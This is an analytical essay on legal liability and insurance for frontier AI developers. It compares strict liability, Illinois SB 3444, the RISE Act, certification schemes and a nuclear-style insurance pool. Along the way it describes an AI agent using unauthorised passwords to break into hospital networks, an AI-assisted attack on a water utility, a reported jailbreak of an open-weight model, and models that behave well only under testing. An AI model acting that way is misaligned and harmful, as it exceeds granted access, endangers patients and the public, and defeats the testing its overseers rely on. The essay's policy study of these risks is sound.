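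The electricity comparison also raises an economic problem, because strict liability could keep some worthwhile models off the market, particularly ones whose benefits go mostly to people who never buy them. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion a year to the world, causes $15 billion a year in expected losses, and earns its developer $10 billion a year in profit. The world is better off with the model, but strict liability would turn the developer's profit into a $5 billion loss. Weil argues that strict liability should not block useful AI, because developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the harm if a model's benefits exceed its risks. The developer could raise its prices, as Weil expects, and business customers who gain a lot would probably pay. However, it could not charge a patient whose cure came from research that the model had sped up. Weil's argument is strongest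 for commercial agents, such as the hospital contractor's, whose buyers receive most of the value.

### Holding developers liable for other people's crimes

At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks. If such an attack poisoned a city's water, the attacker would deserve most of the blame. Making the developer pay for the harm can seem unfair, especially if the developer had good safeguards and the attacker worked hard to defeat them.

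Courts have reached different results on whether companies are liable when criminals misuse dangerous materials. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store near Anchorage to cover up their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies storing the explosives strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings. But in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a suit by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against a company they accused of making the bomb's ammonium nitrate. The companies in Alaska still controlled their explosives when the thieves arrived, whereas ICI had sold its product and no longer controlled it. An AI developer that sells access to its model over the internet resembles the companies in Alaska, because it keeps control of the model.

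Weil also answers the comparison with gun makers, whom a 2005 federal law protects from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. He points out that nobody can make a gun that works for self-defense but not for murder, while AI developers are building safeguards that block some uses and allow others. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for weak safeguards, but ordinary negligence law already covers those, and it is less obvious why developers should pay when their safeguards were excellent. The case for strict liability then depends on the argument that even excellent safeguards may not be enough, and that developers should have to weigh this risk before release.

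A criminal who misuses AI can still go to prison if the developer has to pay. Developer liability matters because the criminal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. The first problem listed in a statement to senators published by LawAI, a research institute, is that existing law "will under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI." Lawmakers who find the ARCH Act too harsh on this point could copy the Rhode Island approach, which covers what the model does on its own and leaves deliberate misuse to negligence law. Victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would then be no better off than they are now.

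### Open-weight models and smaller developers

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Once people have copies, the developer cannot watch for misuse or withdraw a dangerous model. The ARCH Act would still make a frontier developer strictly liable for five years for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from a published model, including modified versions of it. Few companies would then give a model away, since they would earn little from it directly and risk unlimited liability.

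Losing open models would have drawbacks. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban them, arguing that they strengthen defenses and make the technology more transparent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. There is some evidence of the dangers. The British company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and got it to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. Weil would accept the withdrawal of some models. He argues that society should want caution when a developer's expected liability approaches the benefits of its model.

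The effect on smaller companies depends on the bill. The ARCH Act applies only to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and it exempts universities and companies that build on someone else's model. The bill's text applies this threshold to the company, so a developer that had once crossed it would also be liable for a smaller model capable of catastrophe. The institute's summary instead describes the threshold as a limit on which models count. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act has no such threshold and treats anyone who develops, maintains or controls a sufficiently capable model as a frontier developer. The AI LEAD Act covers companies of any size. A startup would have more reason to fear those two bills, although it would be liable only if its product were found defective or it were found careless.

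Companies might also move to a place with weaker rules. Weil notes that they would still be liable for harm in the United States, but that a victim may be unable to collect from a developer with few assets in the country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. That would make it easier to sue the maker of a foreign open-weight model, but not to collect damages.

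## The case for limiting the liability of developers who meet safety conditions

Strict liability might keep some models off the market, and Weil would accept that. Others see this possibility as a reason to instead give developers a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it meets conditions that a legislature set in advance. Illinois considered such a bill for AI disasters in 2026. OpenAI testified in favor of the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI then told legislators that it did not support the bill's central provision.

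### Why a legislature might protect developers

The economic argument works best for products that earn little but help many people. Suppose a developer offers vaccine researchers a version of its model that answers detailed biology questions. The product earns $3 million a year and speeds up research worth far more to the public. The developer also estimates a one-in-10,000 chance each year that somebody will use the product to make a weapon and cause $50 billion in damage. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would cost an average of $5 million a year, and withdrawing the product would make business sense. Congress accepted a similar argument about vaccine makers in 1986.

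Negligence law avoids this result only in theory, by holding that a careful developer owes nothing. A jury would judge the developer's care after a disaster, when every missed warning looks obvious, and the developer can't know beforehand which missing precaution will decide the case.

By the same numbers, the argument is more convincing for marginal products, and for small companies that one verdict could bankrupt, than for the main products of the largest developers. An average cost of $5 million a year shouldn't stop the release of a flagship model that earns billions. If the expected cost is large enough to stop the release, the disaster is not so remote, and the public might prefer the delay.

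A safe harbor could also make it clearer to companies what they have to do. Today a developer can follow every rule and still lose a negligence case, whereas under a safe harbor, compliance would be enough to protect it. This guidance would be more useful to engineers if the conditions required particular safety tests than if they required reports, because a reporting rule mainly specifies what to write.

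Finally, a legislature can offer companies protection from liability in exchange for information about their systems' failures. A company that records its own failures creates evidence that can be used against it. If an AI agent exceeds its permissions in testing, a cautious lawyer may advise the engineers to write as little as possible about it. Protection from suits would make companies somewhat less afraid to keep such records, and the public would learn about problems that might otherwise stay inside the company. The exchange is worthwhile only if the company discloses more than the law already requires.

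### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill covers any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing, whereas California's SB 1047 required both. PPC Land (2026) cites a *Wired* report that the definition would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The maker of a small specialized model would get no protection, however dangerous or safe the model was.

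The protection applies to "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that a gang directed step by step fits neither description, so the developer could still be liable for it. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill it counts only if the casualties or damage reach these thresholds.

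Other AI laws use thresholds like these to decide when a company has extra duties, but SB 3444 uses its threshold to decide when a developer can claim protection from liability. In the hospital case, the 60 deaths alone would not meet the threshold, so the developer could be sued as usual. If the canceled operations had also seriously injured 40 people, the total would reach 100 and the developer could claim protection. The developer would then have an incentive to prove that more people were harmed, and the families would have the opposite incentive.

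A developer that meets the conditions "shall not be held liable for critical harms". The clause isn't limited to negligence, so it would seem to block product liability and strict liability claims too. It protects only developers, so the contractor that built the hospital agent would remain fully exposed to liability, the reverse of its position under the ARCH Act.

A developer loses the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill does not define recklessness or settle which side has to prove it. The developer must also have published two documents on its website:

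- A safety and security protocol, with a high-level summary of how the developer tests for critical harm, what level of risk it considers critical, what it might do at that level, and how it reduces the risk. The protocol must also cover cybersecurity, monitoring after release, when a model needs further assessment, and "whether and how" outsiders assess the risks.
- A transparency report for each frontier model, which identifies the model and summarizes the test results and the steps taken in response.

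The developer may redact either document to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information. The bill sets no minimum standard for the tests, and a protocol could satisfy the clause on outside assessors by stating that the developer uses none. The developer must have followed its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. On a literal reading, a company that promised to monitor its agents and stopped the day after release would still meet this condition, although it might lose the protection if its conduct was reckless.

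Several clauses make the conditions even easier to meet. A developer needs no new documents for a model if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated. A developer that already has a similar protocol can qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. In August 2025, OpenAI had similarly urged California's Governor Newsom to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

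Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counts. The largest developers already have to publish a safety framework and reports on new models under California's SB 53, so they could probably gain protection from Illinois residents' claims without disclosing anything new.

The bill provides for no auditor, no agency to review the documents, and no penalty for a poor protocol. A developer that uses the federal route must file a certificate with the attorney general. A false statement in the certificate violates the act, but the bill sets no fine for it. The whole act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

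### A careless developer and 150 deaths

Suppose the hospital shutdown had killed 150 patients. Before releasing the model, the developer had tested it in 1,000 simulated networks. In three of them, the model used passwords that nobody had given it. A safety engineer asked for two more weeks of tests, but the managers sincerely believed that a bug in the simulator explained the failures and released the model on schedule.

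Suppose delaying for the extra tests would have cost $10 million and cut the chance of the disaster by four percentage points, and a court would award each family $5 million, or $750 million in all. The tests would then have prevented an average of $30 million in damages for $10 million, so skipping them was careless under Learned Hand's inequality. It was probably not reckless, because the managers didn't believe the danger was real.

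In an ordinary negligence suit, the families would also have to show that the tests would have revealed the flaw in time. If they succeeded, the developer could owe the full $750 million. Under SB 3444, it would owe nothing if it had published its documents and followed its protocol. The bill would apply because the deaths exceed its threshold, no person directed the agent, and breaking into the other hospitals' networks would be a crime if a person did it. The families could still sue the contractor. If the contractor and its insurer could together pay $20 million, each family would receive about $133,000.

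If the same carelessness caused only 60 deaths, few serious injuries and less than $1 billion in property damage, the developer could owe $300 million under the bill, which is more than it would owe for the larger accident.

The protection might not keep the 150-death case out of court. The families would argue that the managers had known the truth, and would search the company's messages for anyone who had doubted the simulator explanation. A developer might therefore avoid investigating a strange test result closely, though a court could treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness. Families in the other three states might also avoid the Illinois law, because courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

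### OpenAI's testimony and its reversal

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 became news in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified in favor of the bill and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to *Wired*, as quoted by PPC Land. Niedermeyer thought state laws could work if they led toward a common federal system. Jamie Radice, also of OpenAI, told *Wired* that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. In the quoted remarks, neither representative argued that victims should lose their claims.

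Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told *Fortune* that transparency legislation should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company instead backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and made them liable for some injuries to children.

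Weil called the OpenAI-backed bill "pretty indefensible", telling Munis that it required very little of developers and gave them almost total protection from liability for extreme events. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that proving intent would be very hard in a case involving AI, and that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when its activities are highly dangerous. Her second point is true only under strict liability, which courts have not yet applied to AI. The bill would raise what victims must prove from carelessness, the standard in ordinary negligence, to recklessness. That is a smaller change than Lior's comparison suggests, but it would still decide the case of the 150 families.

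Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, said that 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the question left out the bill's conditions, so the poll shows that immunity is unpopular but doesn't show what people would think of a safe harbor with demanding conditions. Cunningham told *Politico* in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

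In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the statement from the newsletter *Transformer*. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

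The explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 does not require any developer to publish a protocol or a report. It only makes publication a condition of the liability protection, so the bill would have done almost nothing without the safe harbor that OpenAI disowned. The company may have expected legislators to rewrite the bill, as Cunningham did, and it had already told *Politico* that it would work toward penalties like those in California and New York. But it could easily have objected to the safe harbor in April and, by its own account, did not.

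OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the disclosure and audit bill that became law in July. *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) describes an eight-bill package that Cunningham led in May, which included SB 315 but not his own SB 3444. Senators extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). BillTrack50 still listed it in committee in mid-July. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators pass it first.

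### The RISE Act and professional mistakes

A federal bill offers a narrower safe harbor with stricter documentation requirements. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. It would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers, use AI to serve clients. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) reports Lummis's argument that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained people use their tools responsibly.

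If an AI tool misses a tumor on a scan and the radiologist using it signs the report without looking closely, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice but could not sue a developer that had met the bill's conditions. Lummis reasons that a professional has a duty to check the tool's work and can do so only if its maker discloses what it can and can't do. The patient would also usually have someone to collect from, because most doctors carry malpractice insurance.

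To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card describing, for example, the model's training data, intended uses, performance and known limitations. It would also have to publish a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* explains that the developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. SB 3444 allows redactions for any proprietary information and requires no justification. The RISE Act would also require updates within 30 days of a new version or the discovery of a significant way the model can fail, and would not protect recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*.

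These rules address everyday professional errors much better than disasters. The RISE Act would not protect the developer from the families' claims, because no doctor or engineer chose to shut down the hospital networks. But it could apply to a disaster caused by one professional's mistake. If an engineer relied on a faulty AI calculation and a bridge collapsed with 120 people on it, the developer might be protected, and the engineer's insurance would probably cover only a fraction of the loss.

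Under the bill's basic design, no federal agency would approve the documents in advance. Professionals, competitors and researchers could read them, and a court would decide whether they met the conditions once a developer claimed immunity. That check would be stronger than the one in SB 3444, because a developer could lose its protection over an unexplained redaction or an outdated model card. Congress has shown little interest in the bill. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026.

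### Safe harbors that require more than a published report

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would tie a developer's liability protection to certification by an outside body. Under the 2025 text, the state attorney general would choose private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" after reviewing their plans for judging and reducing risk. A developer could ask one of them to certify a model, and could use the certificate in its defense if the model later injured someone or damaged property. The organization would keep monitoring the developer and could withdraw the certificate. The attorney general could remove an organization that lost its independence or failed to follow its plan. Legislators had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

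This design better justifies the protection. In the 150-death case, a competent certifier might have asked about the three failed simulations and refused to accept the simulator explanation without more tests. But developers would choose among the certifiers and presumably pay them, so a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The attorney general could remove lenient certifiers, but would need staff who understood frontier models well enough to recognize which certifiers were lenient. The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers rather than the developers.

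A court can instead check whether a developer met the conditions. Ohio has used this approach for data breaches since 2018. A company can defend itself against certain negligence claims by proving that it followed a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as the federal government's cybersecurity framework. It does not need a certificate. A similar law for AI would have to wait for standards detailed enough to follow, and the standards for frontier models are much less settled than those for protecting customer records.

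| Safe harbor | What the company must do | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, Illinois | Publish a protocol and a report, follow the protocol before release, and avoid reckless or intentional harm | Nobody before a disaster; perhaps a court afterward | In committee in July 2026; not passed |
| RISE Act, Congress | Publish and update a model card and specification, and explain redactions | Readers of the documents; a court if someone sues | In committee in June 2026; not passed |
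| SB 813, California (2025 text) | Obtain and keep a certificate for the model | A private certifier, overseen by the attorney general | Not passed by the end of 2025 |
| Ohio's data-breach law | Maintain and follow a program that meets a recognized standard | A court, after a breach | In force since 2018; not written for AI |

Better checks would make it less likely that a careless developer received protection, but they would not compensate victims. If a certified model killed 150 people and the defense succeeded, the families would have to collect from the contractor or receive nothing. Miller quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI calling SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Bullock told *Politico* that requiring AI companies to carry insurance would be a "decent step" instead.

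## The case for capped liability and compulsory insurance, as in nuclear power

If AI developers had to carry insurance, victims could collect from an insurer even after a developer went bankrupt. Nuclear power companies have faced a similar requirement since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act limits what the industry owes for an accident, and in exchange the industry must arrange much of the money beforehand. Some scholars want Congress to pass a similar law for AI developers.

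### Why Congress limited nuclear liability

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on nuclear material and encouraged private companies to build power plants, but they hesitated. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), written for a group of nuclear contractors, attributes the hesitation to uncertainty over liability. The government had promised to cover the liability of the contractors who built the atomic bomb, but it had made no such promise to electric utilities.

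Insurers had no accident record to price the risk from. Together they offered $60 million of cover per reactor, then a large amount for one industrial site. The Atomic Energy Commission, which at the time both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory how much damage a severe accident could do. The laboratory's March 1957 study, known as WASH-740, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, or about $80 billion in today's money. Reactor makers told Congress that such an accident was extremely unlikely and that they would leave the business unless Congress limited their liability.

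Under the 1957 Act, a reactor owner had to buy $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised to pay victims up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability at that $560 million, about 8% of the damage in the worst case.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. If an accident exhausted the private insurance, the owner of every large reactor would have to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. The total available grew as new plants opened, and by 1982 it had replaced the federal promise to pay for large reactors. Congress raised the contributions sharply in 1988, which lifted the limit on liability from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion, according to Brown. The latest extension, in 2024, lets the government bring new reactors into the system until the end of 2065.

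### How the system would pay for an accident today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and administers the Act as it applies to them. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. All of it comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk because none wants to bear it alone. In 2025 the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

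If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the system share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens, so the $15 billion it could provide is a legal claim on companies that own valuable power plants, rather than money already set aside.

| Damage to the public | Paid by the site's insurance | Paid by all reactor owners | Cost per reactor | Left without a guaranteed payer |
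|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | About $47 million | Nothing |
| $25 billion | $500 million | About $15 billion | About $158 million | About $9.5 billion |

In the $25 billion accident, a surcharge of up to 5% could raise another $750 million from the owners, but about $8.7 billion would remain uncovered. Victims might also have to wait for payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The industry would therefore supply about $2.3 billion a year and need almost seven years to pay its full share. Once payments exceed 15% of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for dividing the rest, so that some is left for people who fall ill years later.

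The Act also "channels" liability to the plant's operator, whose insurance covers anyone legally responsible for the accident. If a faulty valve caused a radiation leak, victims could still sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance would pay. Many other countries allow suits only against the operator. American law sends the cases to the federal district court for the area where the accident happened. Ordinary home and business insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, so for most victims the Act is the main source of compensation.

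After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator must give up most of its legal defenses, including that it was careful. The result is close to strict liability, though victims must still prove that the accident caused their injuries. In a smaller accident, state law determines whether victims must also prove carelessness.

For large American reactors, the law doesn't guarantee the final layer of government money that descriptions of the system often include. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, includes it. Congress has promised to review any accident that exceeds the limit and take whatever action it considers necessary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims of a $25 billion accident would have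 to persuade Congress to pay the last $9 billion or so. European countries commit public money in advance, though the total available is smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum amounts under their main nuclear treaty as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member countries together.

### Three Mile Island

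The largest test of the Act came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance staff reached nearby Harrisburg the next day, and within a week they had advanced living expenses to 2,400 people who had left their homes. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which supports the Act, lists early insurance payments of about $1.2 million in evacuation costs to 3,170 claimants and $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. Recipients did not have to prove that the plant's owner had been careless.

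The lawsuits took much longer, and the last ended in 2003. In 1981 the insurers agreed to a $25 million settlement. Residents and businesses within 25 miles of the plant would share $20 million for their financial losses, and the other $5 million would create a public health fund. By 1997 the insurers had spent about $70 million, including $28 million on expenses rather than compensation. The total stayed well below the $140 million of private insurance available at the time, and no accident since has required contributions from other reactor owners.

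After Three Mile Island, the operator kept its defenses because the NRC decided that the accident did not meet the official definition of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. In 1996 a federal judge rejected the claims of ten residents who blamed the accident for their cancers, because they had too little evidence that they had received a harmful dose. They would have needed that evidence even if the operator had lost its defenses. An AI law modeled on the Act could speed up compensation for people whose losses are obvious, such as patients moved out of a hospital, but do little for those who can't show what harmed them.

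### The Supreme Court's approval and the size of the subsidy

An environmental group and people living near two planned Duke Power plants challenged the liability limit in court. A federal trial judge ruled it unconstitutional, partly because it could leave accident victims without full compensation and encourage carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The justices accepted that Congress had a rational reason for the limit, which was to get private companies to build reactors. They admitted that any figure Congress chose would "of necessity, be arbitrary", but did not think this made the limit unlawful.

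The Court also called the Act a reasonably just substitute for the lawsuits it restricted, citing the guaranteed fund, the waived defenses and Congress's promise to act if the money ran out. It did not decide whether the Constitution requires a substitute at all. Given this ruling, an AI law with a similar bargain would have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected developers without providing victims any money, would have had less support from this precedent.

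Critics call the limit a subsidy, because without it reactor owners would have to pay for larger accidents or buy more insurance. Roughly, the annual subsidy per reactor is

p × (L − C),

where p is the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the limit, L is the average damage in such an accident, and C is the limit. Suppose the average damage is $50 billion above the limit. If the chance is one in 10,000 per year, the subsidy is $5 million per reactor. If it is one in a million, the subsidy is only $50,000.

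Published estimates vary almost as widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that the limit was worth about $22 million a year per reactor after the 1988 changes. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, but warned that nobody knew the chance of a catastrophe well enough to be confident in the figure.

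Taxpayers have so far paid nothing, as supporters sometimes point out, and Trout and colleagues note that the system has even brought the government a modest profit. But the government is in effect giving away insurance against a rare disaster, which would show no loss until one happened. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that a similar American accident involving three reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide who bore the remaining damage of more than $42 billion.

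### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Cristian Trout has developed the most detailed plan for applying these ideas to AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models face limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance for these events. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would presumably gain customers if insurance became compulsory.

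In the hospital case, the 60 families would sue only the developer and would not have to prove that it had been careless. At $5 million per death, their claims would come to $300 million, which a policy as large as a nuclear site's could cover. Exclusive liability would protect the contractor from the families' suits, even if it had left the passwords on a shared server. But Trout and colleagues note that under such rules the company that pays can usually try to recover money from others who were at fault. That would still give the contractor a reason to be careful. The ARCH Act, by contrast, would stop the developer from recovering the money by contract.

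A liability cap can help victims if it comes with compulsory insurance. Suppose a developer with $10 billion causes a $60 billion disaster. Under unlimited liability, it goes bankrupt and the victims share at most $10 billion. If the law caps its liability at $30 billion but requires it to insure for the full $30 billion, they share $30 billion. The extra money comes entirely from the insurance. The cap matters because, without one, insurers would refuse to sell a policy or would charge more than most developers could pay.

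This argument works less well for the richest companies. Google could pay much more than $30 billion, so the same cap might reduce what victims receive. Trout would set the cap well above what the liable companies could pay. He suggests that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers do less work on AI without making them more careful, though he offers no data for that figure. Private insurers could not supply close to $200 billion. After almost 70 years, the nuclear pool provides $500 million per site, one four-hundredth of that amount.

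Trout also argues that compulsory insurance would improve safety. The developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and an annual premium would make them pay part of the cost before an accident. Insurers would have a reason to inspect their customers because their own money would be at stake. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

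Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns against requiring every AI company to carry, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete on price and learn about the risk from claims, which is a poor way to learn about catastrophes. The largest developers could also comply by buying policies from their own insurance subsidiaries, which would leave the risk with the developers. Trout would instead require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, and ban them from using such subsidiaries. He would like them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because they know the technology and would be reluctant to pay for one another's carelessness.

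He also has an unusual argument for combining insurance with strict liability. If insurance were required under ordinary negligence law, a single insurer that covered every developer might save money by keeping safety standards low, because courts judge negligence partly by industry practice and its customers would look careful by comparison. Under strict liability, this would not work, because the insurer would pay for the accident either way.

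Price may be the plan's weakest point. A one-reactor nuclear site pays about 0.2% of its coverage limit each year. Trout expects any insurers willing to cover AI catastrophes to charge more than 10% and add many exclusions. For $500 million of cover, that would be over $50 million a year, compared with $1.1 million at the nuclear rate. The largest developers could afford this, but within ten years their premiums would add up to more than the coverage limit.

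### Government money for the losses insurers won't cover

Some possible losses are too large for any private insurer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for these losses and charge developers compulsory fees based on the risk they pose. Trout thinks the fees would show developers which risks to reduce more clearly than Weil's punitive damages for near misses would, and with less litigation, provided that someone can price the risk accurately. That is hard because the government would be setting fees for events that have never happened.

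The fees would pay for safety research through a method called quadratic financing. Companies contribute to the projects they find useful, and the fund tops up each project so that its total equals

(√a + √b + √c + …)²,

where a, b, c and so on are the contributions from different companies. If one company gives $4 million, the project receives no top-up. If four companies give $1 million each, it receives $16 million in all. The formula favors research that helps the whole industry, which a single developer has little reason to fund because its rivals would benefit too.

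Trout and colleagues later outlined a system for catastrophic AI losses in which private insurers would pay first, then an industry mutual, then the government. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the private layer would cover about $500 million and the mutual's layer would be in the low tens of billions. In return for promising to cover losses above that, the government could require stronger security or more openness from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons.

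CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer of coverage now but wait for better data on AI incidents before deciding its size. It reasons that the promise will cost the government nothing if private insurers can cope. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey do expect private cover to grow, as it did for cyberattacks. But a federal promise has a cost even in years without claims, because it could relieve developers of part of the expected cost of a catastrophe. Economists have tried to measure the same subsidy for nuclear reactors. The government could offset it by charging a high enough fee.

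Another legal scholar, Renée Henson, argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) that AI qualifies as an abnormally dangerous activity because even its creators admit that they don't know what it can do. She would pair strict liability with an umbrella policy similar to Price-Anderson's for nuclear power. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson 2025) develops the insurance proposal, with a pricing model and government oversight.

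Henson's examples include risk-management tools in health care and self-driving cars, so her plan would reach well beyond frontier developers. It would help a patient injured by a diagnostic tool whose maker had no insurance for AI. But such injuries are smaller and more frequent than nuclear accidents, and insurers can learn to price them from experience. Price-Anderson covers only nuclear incidents, so a worker who falls off a ladder at a power plant has to rely on ordinary insurance. The case for federal money is stronger for the rare disasters Trout concentrates on than for the everyday accidents Henson would also include.

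### Fewer companies and a hazard that nobody can measure

The nuclear industry spreads the cost of an accident over 95 reactors, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If five developers had to raise the same $15 billion in equal shares, each would owe $3 billion. The largest could pay that, but a developer with $500 million in annual revenue could not. Congress could set each share in proportion to revenue, but then the biggest company would pay most of the total and be close to insuring itself. The developer that caused the disaster might also be bankrupt, in which case the other four would have to cover its share.

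Even if the pool worked, it could be far too small. A fund the size of the nuclear industry's would cover about 1% of the cost of a pandemic a tenth as damaging as COVID-19. A system like the nuclear one would work better for medium-sized disasters, such as the hospital shutdown or an attack that did a few billion dollars of damage.

The lack of data on AI catastrophes is a weaker objection than it seems, because Congress created the nuclear scheme in 1957, when nobody could estimate the chance of a reactor accident either. But aashishreddy points out, in a short essay on the precedent, that reactor designs were fairly stable and that physics limited how they could fail. Most of what an inspector learned about a plant one year still applied the next. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so an insurer's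 experience with last year's models is soon out of date. They would have insurers rely more on testing each system before covering it. Testing should reveal common failures but may miss a model that behaves well only during tests.

### Licensing, location and misuse

Price-Anderson also depends on a regulator, the NRC. Nobody can run a commercial reactor without an NRC license, and an owner can't keep the license without insurance. The NRC writes safety rules, inspects plants and can shut them down, so insurers only had to add their own inspections. No American company needs a license to train a frontier model. Congress could still require insurance and fine developers that lacked it, but insurers would then have to do much of the safety work that the NRC does for reactors. Trout himself sees insurance as a supplement to regulation.

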